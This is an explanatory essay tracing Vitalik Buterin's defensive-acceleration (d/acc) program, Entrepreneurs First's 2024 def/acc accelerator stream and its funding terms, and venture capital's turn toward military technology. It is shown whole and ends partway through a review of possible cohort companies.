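# Defensive acceleration and national defense technology in startup and venture circles

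## What defensive acceleration originally meant

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a program for deciding which technologies to develop first. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, from vaccines to secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin set the program out in November 2023. At 19 he had created Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) called the world's second-most-valuable blockchain. (A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so that no single company or government has to run it.)

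In May 2024 Entrepreneurs First, a London company that helps people found startups, adopted a variant of the phrase, def/acc. During the same period, venture investors were funding companies that sell to armed forces. How closely these developments are related depends partly on what Buterin originally included in "defense."

### The essay and its occasion

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in praise of technology and markets. Buterin (2023) replied a month later in *My techno-optimism*, agreeing in part. He shared the enthusiasm, pointing to a chart of life expectancy over the last century on which the long rise dwarfs the drops during both world wars. But he argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit alone to produce them. In his account, the ozone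 layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate drew in engineers and research money.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that technology in general should advance as fast as possible, and it gained many followers in 2023. Buterin sympathized with some of it, such as the impatience with slow drug approval, but thought it careless about artificial intelligence and too trusting about weapons. He also disliked a remedy then popular among people worried about AI, which was to give a single body a monopoly on the most advanced systems. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would prefer such a monopoly or a ten-year delay for everyone. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine, and in seven by at least two to one. The samples were small and self-selected, so the polls are weak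 evidence about the general public. Buterin took the results as a sign that people trust no existing institution with that much power.

The essay appealed to people who otherwise disagreed. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin in 2024, noted that both Andreessen and a social media account devoted to the dangers of AI had shared it approvingly. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised it for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. A reader could therefore endorse d/acc while caring about only one part of it.

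Buterin said the "d" could stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). The idea is to promote technologies that reduce risk and discourage those that increase it.

### Two conditions, and the argument that joins them

In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay published in January 2025, Buterin (2025) asked for technologies that favor defense over offense and do not depend on handing more power to a central authority. Both ideas appear in the 2023 essay, but not as a checklist. Anyone who borrowed the phrase in 2024 did so before Buterin had reduced it to two conditions.

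The first condition concerns the offense-defense balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending. It is often unclear how to classify a technology. Buterin counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, and he concedes that a technology may play different roles over different periods.

Buterin draws on geography to argue for joining the two conditions. Switzerland devolves much of its power to cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival partly to skilled politics and partly to the Alps. The peoples of Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands described by the political scientist James C. Scott, stayed free of lowland states for similar reasons. Following the historian Sarah Paine, Buterin argues that the sea protects island powers because it makes invasion hard but leaves voluntary trade easy. The open Eurasian steppe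 had no such barrier, and he regards its political history as the reverse of Switzerland's.

Where conquest is easy, a small self-governing community must find a protector or become a conqueror. In the follow-up, Buterin expects a period of war of all against all, followed by "rule by the strongest." Technology such as a fast vaccine or a secure operating system could protect a community roughly as a mountain range protected a canton.

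The historical argument rests on a few selected cases, and one of Buterin's own examples fits it poorly. Castles favored the defender, but feudal lordship grew up around them. Buterin says in the follow-up that he does not mean that kind of defense. Easy defense therefore does not produce free government on its own, and the condition about central power is a separate requirement.

He also considers people who accept only one of the two conditions. Decentralization without defense amounts to e/acc with many players, any of whom may cause a catastrophe or set themselves up permanently as the protector against one. Some people who hold this view also call themselves d/acc. Defense without decentralization leads toward schemes such as the "freedom tag," a hypothetical device that everyone would wear and that would upload sound and video for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the danger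 often starts at the center. He cites Covid, noting that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. This objection also applies to national defense, because an army is a central authority.

Critics in AI safety argued that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, too soon for defensive technology alone to help. Buterin answered that he would start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorization, which would apply to every machine or to none. This is a small departure from his rule against central power, though he designed the system to make it hard for those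 in control to exempt their friends.

### The four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, and the world of bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

Macro physical defense covers large physical threats, from armies to the collapse of supply chains. It includes anti-missile systems, but Buterin gives more weight to infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines fail, because he expects disrupted supplies to kill more people in a nuclear war than the initial blast and radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Starlink is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military customers or applications. Ukrainian households and soldiers both rely on it. It fits the condition on defense better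 than the condition on central power, because one company, SpaceX, owns it.

In the world of atoms, small-scale defense means biological defense. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, has paid for research on far-UVC lamps, which use short-wavelength ultraviolet light to disable airborne viruses in occupied rooms. The fund requires grantees to make their work open source so that others can inspect and copy it. Buterin hopes that cleaner air and quickly made local vaccines will leave governments no reason to impose mandates.

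In cyber defense, such as protecting a digital wallet from thieves, nobody seriously disputes who the attacker is. One such defense is the security chip inside a phone, which runs its own small operating system and can protect secret keys even after a hacker has taken over the rest of the device.

Information defense deals with disputed cases such as misinformation. Buterin's favorite tool is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes approved by users across the political spectrum, rather than simply the most popular ones, which makes the system harder for one faction to control. He admits to some "shoehorning" in this domain, since several of the tools he likes help people reach agreement rather than defend them against anything.

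The emphasis had changed little a year later. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) concluded a one-day d/acc event at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. The organizers' list of fields included crypto security, public epistemics, biological defense, neurotechnology and decentralized AI. The entry for the large-scale physical domain was "physical resilience," and nothing on the list was military.

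### Why privacy belongs to the program

Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "The sky is high and the emperor is far away." In the past, even despots couldn't watch everyone, so people in distant provinces had some freedom. Surveillance combined with AI to interpret the data could remove that limit. A protective system that gathers everyone's data in one place would add to the danger, although public health needs data about people.

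In the follow-up essay, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Many thousands of people share readings from air testers and carbon dioxide sensors, and a user with an immune condition has a personal assistant that recommends the safest venues based on the pooled data. Buterin's devices rely on two mathematical tools instead of sending every reading, with its time and place, to a company or a ministry, which would be simpler to build.

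A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the underlying data. Suppose a patient wants to report an infection. The laboratory digitally signs the test result and sends it to the patient's phone, which computes a proof of the statement "I hold a positive result from this week, signed by an accredited laboratory." A health agency's computer then checks the proof. The phone has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes if the statement is false. The agency learns that the statement is true but doesn't see the patient's name or the rest of the record. The phone can also attach a code that would repeat if the same result were submitted twice, so the agency can count each case once without identifying the patient.

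Totals can still leak. If a village's count rises by one just after a newcomer visits the clinic, the neighbors can guess why. Differential privacy, the other tool, adds random noise to published figures. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most about 1.105, too little for the neighbors to conclude much.

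On this view, the defense depends on privacy, because people share medical information more readily when they trust that it will serve only one purpose. They have good reason to fear misuse. Crypto News Australia's *Vitalik Buterin Urges Open-Source, Verifiable Tech to Safeguard Global Trust* quotes Buterin's warning that thieves could use health data to blackmail patients, and that kidnappers could use location records to work out where to wait for victims.

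Neha Narula, who has led digital currency research at MIT, worries that institutions will routinely ask for such proofs once they become easy to produce (Narula, 2025). A building might, for instance, require proof of health status at the door. The proof would hide the medical record, but a guard could still turn away anyone without one, so cryptography can protect private information without making the balance of power more equal. That protection may not last, either. In *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, Ishtiaque (2026) reported Buterin's concern that advances in AI could weaken the cryptographic systems behind blockchains and encrypted messages.

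Buterin's vocabulary has continued to shift toward personal freedom. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology," meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom or agency. This idea is close to the two original conditions, though its name omits the word "defense."

### Accelerators, venture funds and military work

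An accelerator gives very young companies, or people who have yet to start one, money, advice and introductions for a fixed period, usually in return for a small share of the business. Entrepreneurs First starts with individuals. Under the terms in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024), it pays participants a stipend for 12 weeks while they look for a cofounder and an idea, then invests $125,000 for 8 percent of each company it backs, which values the company at about $1.56 million. It also invests a further $125,000 that converts into shares later, and spends another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money from other investors. In the same announcement, Matt Clifford, the firm's cofounder, defined def/acc as "building technology to protect us from the biggest threats we face," among them pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He quoted and recommended Buterin's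 essay, but his definition keeps only the condition on defense and omits the one on central power.

Those founders may next go to a venture fund. Its managers raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, typically for about ten years, and buy minority stakes in young companies. Most of the stakes return little, so the managers count on a few companies growing large enough to make up for the rest when they go public or sell to a bigger firm. The managers usually keep around a fifth of the profit.

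For years many of these investors avoided defense tech, meaning startups that sell to armed forces, intelligence services, border agencies or other security buyers. Governments bought slowly and favored established contractors, and some funds had promised their own backers not to finance weapons. Engineers could object as well. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. There were exceptions, notably Palantir and Anduril, and attitudes in parts of Silicon Valley were already shifting before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 sped up the change. Cheap drones and commercial software proved useful at the front within weeks, European governments raised their military budgets, and a group of NATO members set up their own venture fund. Andreessen's firm, a16z, now openly promotes military investment.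 In its *American Dynamism* material, it cites more than 350 drone incursions over American military bases in one year and faults the country for not investing in the equipment to stop them.

The (claim that d/acc turned into defense tech combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the label may have changed meaning, in which case people who say "d/acc" or "def/acc" would now use it to refer to national defense. The second is that people and money may have moved from cryptocurrency or AI safety into military technology, which careers and investment records can show even if nobody involved ever used the label. The third is that the products may have changed, so that a company that once built tools for private individuals now builds something different for an army or a border agency. One of these changes can happen without the others. For example, an investor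 can sell cryptocurrency and buy shares in a drone maker without any change to Buterin's program or anyone's code.

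## What Buterin wrote about military technology

Whether "d/acc" drifted toward national defense depends partly on how much national defense it originally included. Buterin's category of macro physical defense includes what people ordinarily call defense, such as missile interceptors, and neither of his founding essays rules out armies. But he distrusted military technology from the start, and said so six months before the def/acc program borrowed his phrase.

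### The bet on a good and dominant power

In his 2023 essay, Buterin discusses weapons when explaining where he disagrees with e/acc. He writes that he feels "particularly ambivalent about the e/acc enthusiasm for military technology." He acknowledges that the good this technology could do was easy to see at the time, because Ukraine was immediately using American-made equipment against an invader.

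Buterin doubts that the case for military technology in that war extends to military technology in general. He argues that to extend it, a person must believe that whichever country leads in technology will "reliably be one of the good guys," in future wars as well as present ones. He asks whether an e/acc has to be an "America maximalist," betting everything on the government's morals and the country's continued success.

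Either of those bets could fail without the other. America might stay strong but come under leaders who use its weapons badly, or it might remain decent but lose its lead to a country that has copied its techniques. Someone who approves of every shipment to Ukraine could still find this troubling, because a weapon can outlast the government that ordered it by decades.

The objection is weaker when the work is for a small country. An engineer who builds air defenses for Estonia isn't counting on Estonia to dominate anyone, but still has to trust future Estonian governments and any other buyers of the system. Buterin's word "ambivalent" is also mild, and he doesn't tell engineers to refuse military work.

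Buterin is much more critical of autonomous armies. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and he credits humans in the loop with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. Robots would remove that check. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., gets angry at people on Twitter at 11, and has a robotic invasion fleet over the border before midnight. He also quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, on the need to justify a war to the people who must fight it. Often the justification is only an excuse, but even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans, and a ruler with a robot army could skip that work. The argument doesn't apply to helmets or field hospitals, but it does apply to well-governed countries, because they too would lose a check on their own rulers.

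In the passage on macro physical defense, Buterin calls resilient infrastructure the "most underrated" technology, ahead of "iron domes," which he says include a new Ukrainian system. Because this is a claim about neglect, someone could agree with it and still think interceptors are essential. Defense ministries already pay for interceptors, while few institutions pay for villages to survive without imports. He adds that tools for living independently of long supply chains carry a low risk of helping an attacker, which is harder to say of most military hardware.

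### Ukraine, then Gaza

Buterin's most favorable comment on a military campaign came in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said Ukraine had no navy, yet had "managed to totally destroy a quarter of the Black Sea Fleet very cheaply." He thought Ukraine was having its greatest success at sea. He added that if faster work on defense made every island impossible to attack, "then maybe that's good." This follows from his argument that water protects free societies much as mountains do. Ukraine destroyed the ships largely with missiles and explosive drone boats, so he was willing to count weapons that sink ships as defense when they keep an invader away.

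He immediately cautioned, in the same 80,000 Hours interview, that military technology very easily has unintended consequences. Someone enters the field because of Ukraine, he said, and "a year later something completely different is happening in Gaza." He did not discuss the rights and wrongs of that war, and his argument doesn't depend on them. An engineer who builds a product for one war can't control which wars later customers use it in. He was also "very sceptical" of choosing one player and trusting it to stay both good and dominant, which repeats the objection from the 2023 essay.

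Buterin's Gaza argument makes most sense as a claim about degree, since a guidance system helps an invasion far more than rooftop solar panels do. Taken strictly, the argument would count against almost any dual-use technology, including vaccines, which also protect invading armies, and Starlink, which he recommends but which serves soldiers as well as households.

A defense founder could also reply that staying out can do harm. If everyone with misgivings about the next war had refused to work on the current one, Ukraine would have had fewer drone boats, and the Russian fleet would have been freer to blockade Ukraine's ports. Buterin briefly raises a risk in his remarks to 80,000 Hours but doesn't weigh it against the harm of staying out.

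Buterin's very long interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours includes only a few sentences on military hardware. Buterin then turned to resilience, asking what the "Starlink of electricity" would be and imagining every home and village with its own solar power. He wanted the same for food, and perhaps for vaccines. Wiblin remarked that they maybe had less to say about classic defense because it was already a bigger topic, and the conversation returned to pandemics.

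In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin also explained why he is reluctant to trust any government with decisive power. Many people might accept world domination by their own government, he said, so he suggested rolling dice to pick a major government, which could be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Buterin, who comes from Russia, described how the Russian state lets a protest go ahead, uses cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants, and sends someone to their doors days or months later. He believed that Russian forces had handled protests in occupied parts of Ukraine the same way in 2022. The example is more relevant to companies that sell surveillance than to those that sell missiles, because an occupying army and a domestic police force can use the same cameras.

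### Militaries as a source of danger

In the January 2025 follow-up, Buterin treats militaries mainly as a threat. If a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, he writes, the actors most likely to be responsible are "realistically militaries." He supports this judgment briefly, citing the frightening things militaries did and the mistakes they made in biosecurity over the past half-century, and the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. He gives no probability and doesn't compare militaries with AI companies in any detail.

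In discussing regulation, Buterin argues that any safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military and corporations that work closely with it. Many defense startups could fall under such an exemption.

Legal liability, Buterin's preferred remedy, doesn't solve the problem either, because militaries are in effect above the law. His fallback, the switch for industrial AI chips, reflects the same worry. At least one of the three signing bodies would have no military affiliation, and a government would find it hard to keep the army's chips running while civilian ones stopped.

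Buterin also dislikes the thinking behind export controls on AI hardware, which he sums up as "we trust our side, but not the other side." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. If limits are necessary, he would rather negotiate equal limits for everyone, even though that is hard.

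Buterin instead wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." To get there, he would favor tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. In practice, that means asking whether one would mind an enemy having the same tool. Few people would object to an enemy having air filters, but they would object strongly to it having a good deal of what armies buy.

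### Where a national defense company would fit

In the follow-up, Buterin removes one part of d/acc at a time and describes what is left, which helps show where defense startups fit.

| Part removed | What is left | Buterin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | e/acc with many players | Catastrophe stays possible, or a protector takes over for good |
| Decentralization and democracy | Safety through central control | The center is often the source of the danger |
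| Acceleration | Slower technology, or economic degrowth | Delay is costly, and whoever cheats most gets ahead |

Buterin treats central control as a matter of degree, ranging from a surveillance tag on every person to biotech companies that keep their work closed and resist public scrutiny. He says slowing down sometimes works, citing the success so far of nuclear non-proliferation, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

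Under the first case, Buterin mentions people who call themselves d/acc but "helpfully describe their focus as 'OFFENSE'." The essay doesn't name them or describe what they build, and it mentions them alongside enthusiasts for decentralized AI, so the passage is weak evidence that the label had already gone military. Buterin complains that they kept decentralization and gave up defense. A company that builds air defenses for a ministry would more likely keep defense and give up decentralization.

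Buterin had expected some misuse of the name. He told 80,000 Hours that when he publishes a post calling something good, people around Ethereum change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and relabel the other 90 percent as part of his vision. He had some sympathy with the worry that e/acc supporters would present their own projects as the defensive version of a technology. He said good memes need "teeth," but neither founding essay sets a test that a company must pass to use the name.

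A startup that sells missile interceptors only to its own defense ministry, under secret contracts, would belong in the second row of the table. It accelerates a defensive technology, but the ministry decides whom to protect and outsiders can't inspect the product. An attack-drone company with the same customer is harder to place, because it may be neither defensive nor decentralized, and Buterin only considers cases with one part missing. The nearest match is the e/acc enthusiasm for weapons that he criticized in 2023. A company that sells cheap radios to villages and the army could keep every part of the program, provided the villagers can run the radios without anyone's permission.

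There is a decent argument for a more generous reading. A defense ministry is a central authority to its own citizens, but to a much larger neighbor, a small country's ministry is one of many scattered players. A weapon that keeps the small country independent also keeps power spread out among states. Buterin partly invites this reading. In the interview he called distrust of authority a prime motivator for "half of geopolitics," because governments fear foreign governments much as individuals fear their own. I think the argument fails once the same company sells to the larger neighbor, and it doesn't support products that a state uses against its own residents.

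Switzerland, his favorite example, fits the generous reading better than he acknowledges. He told 80,000 Hours that its mountains protected it while the Nazis surrounded it for about four years, but he left out the army. Switzerland conscripts its men, and in 1940 its commander planned to fall back to fortifications in the Alps if Germany invaded. Mountains slow an invader much more when someone is defending them, so a community that wants Swiss freedoms may need weapons too. Still, the Swiss army consists mostly of part-time citizen soldiers, many of whom keep their service rifles at home. That is about as decentralized as a national army gets, and it offers little support for a secretive contractor with a single government customer.

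Buterin also reportedly donated to Ukraine in 2022. Even if some of the money bought military equipment, the gift would show only that he wanted Ukraine to survive the invasion, which is consistent with what he wrote about the country a year later. It wouldn't show that he considers weapons a good investment in general.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Buterin's later statements closest to this subject are about AI companies and concentrated power. None of them addresses startups that sell to armed forces, so readers have to infer his view of such startups.

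In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its technology. The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the previous July. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash* reports that Buterin told Anthropic, "Do not back down." Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Anthropic as Pentagon Threatens AI Takeover* quotes him describing fully autonomous weapons and mass privacy violations as things "we all want less of."

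Live Bitcoin News reports that Buterin also said that, in an ideal world, anyone working on such programs would have only the open-weights models everyone else has (models whose files anyone can download and run). He accepted that the world would never get there, but thought that moving even 10 percent closer would be worthwhile. This standard applies the condition about central power to an army. It would rule out a common arrangement in defense tech, in which a company builds something for the military that the public can't have.

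Buterin's December 2025 essay, *Balance of power*, is about power more generally. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he names the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as centers of power, and argues that people value the progress each brings but fear any of them growing too strong. A large defense contractor would be an awkward case for him, since it combines corporate and state power.

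In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on November 28, Buterin (2026) returns at length to the old objection to trusted powers. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness," the advice that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something world-ending should quit and warn the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes that advice. He wants to leave room for a plan in which the more safety-minded companies build up a lead, use it to make their AI safe, and release that AI just before less careful rivals catch up.

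Buterin, who has admired Alexander since his teens, compares this plan with a blunt, nationalistic post by an American tech entrepreneur. The tone is very different, but he thinks the two plans are basically the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He made nearly the same point about weapons in 2023.

His reply borrows the idea of an asymmetric weapon from Alexander's earlier writing, meaning a method that works better for people who are in the right. Logical debate is one, at least in good conditions, but violence is not, because it works just as well for people in the wrong. Buterin adds that in an average conflict both sides may have equally good reasons to think they are right, in which case a side that shows no mercy is "leading the world to ruin." The idea fits his preference for tools that favor protection no matter who owns them. He claims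 only "medium confidence" in the essay.

Alexander answered that he too would prefer a bargain. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, which he accepts might fail. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to do when the other side won't bargain, a question that comes up constantly in national defense. Ukraine in 2022 could not wait for Russia to accept equal limits on both armies. Buterin comes closest to addressing such a case with his concession about American weapons in the 2023 essay.

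One article from wartime Ukraine connects Buterin's phrase with military technology. ZN.ua's *Щит має бути дешевшим за меч* ("The shield must be cheaper than the sword") is about battlefield AI and the law Ukraine needs for it, and its keywords include Buterin's name, "defensive acceleration" and drones with AI. The headline includes his condition about defense but not the one about central power.

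## The Entrepreneurs First program of 2024

The clearest case of an accelerator adopting Buterin's idea is a program that Matt Clifford ran in London in the autumn of 2024. Clifford and Alice Bentinck had founded Entrepreneurs First (EF) in 2011, and it often recruits people straight from university. EF had invested in Buterin's field years before it used his phrase, through Aztec, one of its better-known companies, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep Ethereum transactions private.

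Clifford came to def/acc from government work on AI safety. On his website, he says he led the design of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute. He then took a sabbatical from EF to prepare the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the same month Buterin published his essay. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious civilian research and is loosely modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Back at EF, he looked for a way to help AI turn out well from the private sector, and decided to help people start defensive AI companies.

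### The spear and the shield

In the launch post of 20 May 2024, Clifford argues that progress sometimes creates dangerous capabilities, and that people can respond by banning or regulating the technology ("blunt the spear") or by building better defenses ("strengthen the shield"). As an accelerator, EF can't ban technology, so building defenses was the natural choice.

Clifford illustrates the point with Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, in which North Korea fires a missile at Washington, American interceptors miss it, and the United States and Russia destroy each other. He remarks that with better missile defense, the book would end happily after a few pages.

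Clifford's remark is true of the plot, which depends on stopping one missile early, but it is a weak argument for def/acc. By the end of the book, far more warheads are in the air than any existing system could stop, and the United States had already worked on missile defense for decades without getting a reliable shield against a large attack. Clifford doesn't discuss cost, feasibility, or the possibility that a rival would respond by building more missiles. The remark is a joke in parentheses, meant to make readers who have just been frightened by the book want a shield.

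Clifford qualifies the example in his next sentence, writing that def/acc "isn't (just) about technology for the military," and then asks for better pandemic detection, vaccine development and cyber defense. By including the word "just," he leaves room for military technology while putting most of his emphasis elsewhere. Founders who wanted to build interceptors and founders who wanted nothing to do with armies could both have applied in good faith.

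Clifford also calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch," whatever one thinks of regulation or popular movements. The idea is easy to support, since people who want strict AI laws and people who want none can both approve of a better vaccine. But it is too generous as a general rule, because a program that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that the hospital can fix them will also find them for a thief. Buterin was more careful, since his liability rules and his switch for AI chips would both limit offensive uses.

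### What Clifford kept and what he left out

Clifford recommends Buterin's essay and Nielsen's notes on it. He quotes Buterin on the need for people to choose which technologies to develop, but ends the quotation partway through a sentence. Buterin goes on to say that the formula of "maximize profit" will not automatically arrive at the right directions.

Clifford may have wanted a shorter quotation, but the missing words are awkward for a company that makes its money when startups become valuable. Buterin explained the difficulty more fully in the 2025 follow-up, writing that reducing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models" because a company often earns its profit by being the central point. He therefore wanted new ways to fund open-source work that benefits everyone, though he acknowledged that some businesses can support themselves with open-source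 work, including several that Balvi had funded. A venture program can back those businesses, but it has little to offer a freely copyable project with no paying customers.

Clifford's launch post retains much of Buterin's program. He keeps the central idea of deliberately speeding up some technologies ahead of others and shares Buterin's worry about human agency in a world of powerful AI. He also suggests "Community notes for everything," based on one of Buterin's favorite tools.

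Decentralization, privacy and resilient infrastructure are missing, however. The spelling def/acc also prevents the "d" from standing for decentralization. Privacy is missing even though EF had Aztec, a privacy company, in its portfolio. Buterin had thought resilient infrastructure was more underrated than missile defense, which was Clifford's first example.

The post also contains five questions for founders, which are the best guide to the companies Clifford had in mind. They appear in a passage about AI, so they probably don't cover everything he would have funded. Clifford names governments as buyers, but the other buyers below are inferences.

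| What Clifford asks about | Closest part of Buterin's program | Likely buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Making a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well | Proposals on AI | Companies that use AI agents |
| Tools for governments to fight terrorists and others with stronger cyber capabilities | Cyber defense | Police, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies |
| Preserving a shared sense of reality | Information defense | Social media companies and publishers |
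| Preserving or amplifying human agency | The aim of the whole program | Individuals and employers |
| Preventing, detecting or limiting another pandemic | Biological defense | Health agencies, hospitals and owners of buildings |

None of the five questions calls for a weapon or concerns large physical threats. The one about governments departs furthest from Buterin, because Clifford asks what the authorities will need in order to do more. Buterin valued cyber defense partly because it would leave them with less to do. In his 2023 essay, he argued that the more secure the internet becomes, the less anyone needs to violate people's privacy or resort to "shady international diplomatic tactics" to pursue each hacker.

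Suppose criminals use AI to attack hospitals. One startup sells hospitals an operating system that is much harder to break into. Another sells the police a system that searches millions of private accounts for traces of the attackers. Both could answer Clifford's call for defensive technology, though the second fits his question about governments better. Buterin would have good reason to prefer the first, because it protects hospitals without giving the police new access to people's private messages.

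There is a reasonable case for Clifford's question. A small hospital can't defeat a determined criminal group alone, and somebody has to make arrests. A tool for governments might also be harmless, such as software that repairs a ministry's own servers. But Clifford doesn't tell founders what to do if the government is the threat, which Buterin had worried about from the start.

### The people around the program

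To launch the program, Clifford held an event with LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman. He also announced five others who had agreed to take part.

Two of them had backgrounds in national security. Jason Matheny, a former national security official, was chief executive of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government. Eric Schmidt, identified in the post only as a former head of Google, had also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Kate Bingham had run the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, and Patrick Vallance had been the British government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. Jack Clark was a cofounder of Anthropic.

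Four of the five had therefore held a government role, though mostly not a military one. Bingham's taskforce is an example of how a startup could serve the state without making weapons. It ordered Covid vaccines from several manufacturers before anyone knew which would work, so the companies had a customer in advance. In 2025, Buterin imagined a future in which medical facilities everywhere could make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Such a system would depend much less on a single large buyer.

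The list of names shows whom Clifford could call on, but not what these people told the founders or how much time any of them gave.

In the introduction to its interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours directed listeners to EF's def/acc program and to Clifford's post explaining it. Some of the recruiting therefore reached people who had come to hear about d/acc.

### The terms of investment

In return for the 12-week stipend, EF got an option to buy 8 percent of the company for $125,000 at the end. That price implied a value of $1,562,500 ($125,000 ÷ 0.08) including EF's money, or $1,437,500 without it.

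EF invested the other $125,000 through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, which usually converts to shares when the company next sells stock at a fixed price. Dividing the full $250,000 by 8 percent would overstate the company's valuation, because the SAFE buys shares beyond that 8 percent.

EF's SAFE had most-favored-nation terms, so if the company later gave another investor a SAFE on better terms, EF could claim the same terms. Suppose other investors then put $1 million into SAFEs with a valuation cap of $5 million. The cap is the highest company value at which their money can convert into shares, and in this example it counts all the shares the SAFEs will produce. EF adopts the cap, so its second $125,000 converts into 2.5 percent of the company, and the other investors get 20 percent. These new shares reduce EF's original 8 percent to 6.2 percent, so EF would hold 8.7 percent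 in total before the next investors receive their shares.

EF offered the same money in all its programs. The def/acc stream differed in that Clifford ran it himself, advised every team, brought in the outside speakers, and considered a very small number of teams that had already started building. Those teams received the investment at the start instead of after 12 weeks. The published terms did not reward open-source code, privacy or independence from government customers, so founders who cared about Buterin's second condition got no financial encouragement from EF to pursue it.

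The sums also favored defenses that are cheaper to develop. With $250,000, two founders can write software and perhaps hire an engineer, but they can't develop a missile interceptor. They might build a prototype of something much cheaper and use it to attract a larger investor.

### The search for the cohort's companies

EF doesn't appear to have published a list of the companies from the program. Microsoft offered up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits to startups in what it called EF's "Autumn AI cohort" and described their def/acc theme, but didn't name any of them. Without a list, it's impossible to say what share of the cohort worked on any given threat or how many of its companies sold to governments.

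The best available substitute is the list of startups that Entrepreneurs First (EF) presented to investors at its Demo Day in April 2025. Founders who joined on 2 September 2024 would have finished their 24 weeks in mid-February, so they could be expected to pitch around April. But EF was also running other programs, and the list doesn't show which program each startup came from. Most of the first 24 companies in alphabetical order have no obvious connection with defense of any kind. One automates the management of holiday rentals, another makes video advertisements, and a third inspects returned shoes.

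Three of those 24 fit the def/acc theme well enough that they could plausibly have been in the cohort, but no public source confirms that any of them was.

Mutable Tactics is the military company in the program. EF told investors that the company had beaten 75 teams, including large contractors, in a Danish-Ukrainian competition to counter drones. Entrepreneurs First's company profile, *Mutable Tactics*, gives 2024 as the founding year and lists other uses for the company's drone software, including surveillance, reconnaissance and navigation where GPS doesn't work. Tech.eu's *British defence tech outfit Mutable Tactics raises over $2M in pre-seed round* (2026) describes software that sits between a human operator and a drone and helps when communication fails in combat. Investors in the $2.1 million round included EF and the UK government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Shooting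 down incoming drones is easy to classify as defense, but reconnaissance and coordination also help attackers, so the product as a whole is harder to classify.

HelmGuard addresses cybercrime for private-sector customers. According to Entrepreneurs First, its chief executive, John Daley, spent eight years as an executive at Palantir and led that company's largest cybersecurity deal, worth $200 million over five years. At Demo Day, HelmGuard had pilots with financial firms. By September 2026 it had raised $7.3 million, and Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026) describes a product that uses AI agents to check risk and compliance for banks, insurers, healthcare companies and industrial firms. Daley left a company known for its military and intelligence work to sell security software to civilian businesses, which is the opposite of a drift into defense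 tech, though he is only one person.

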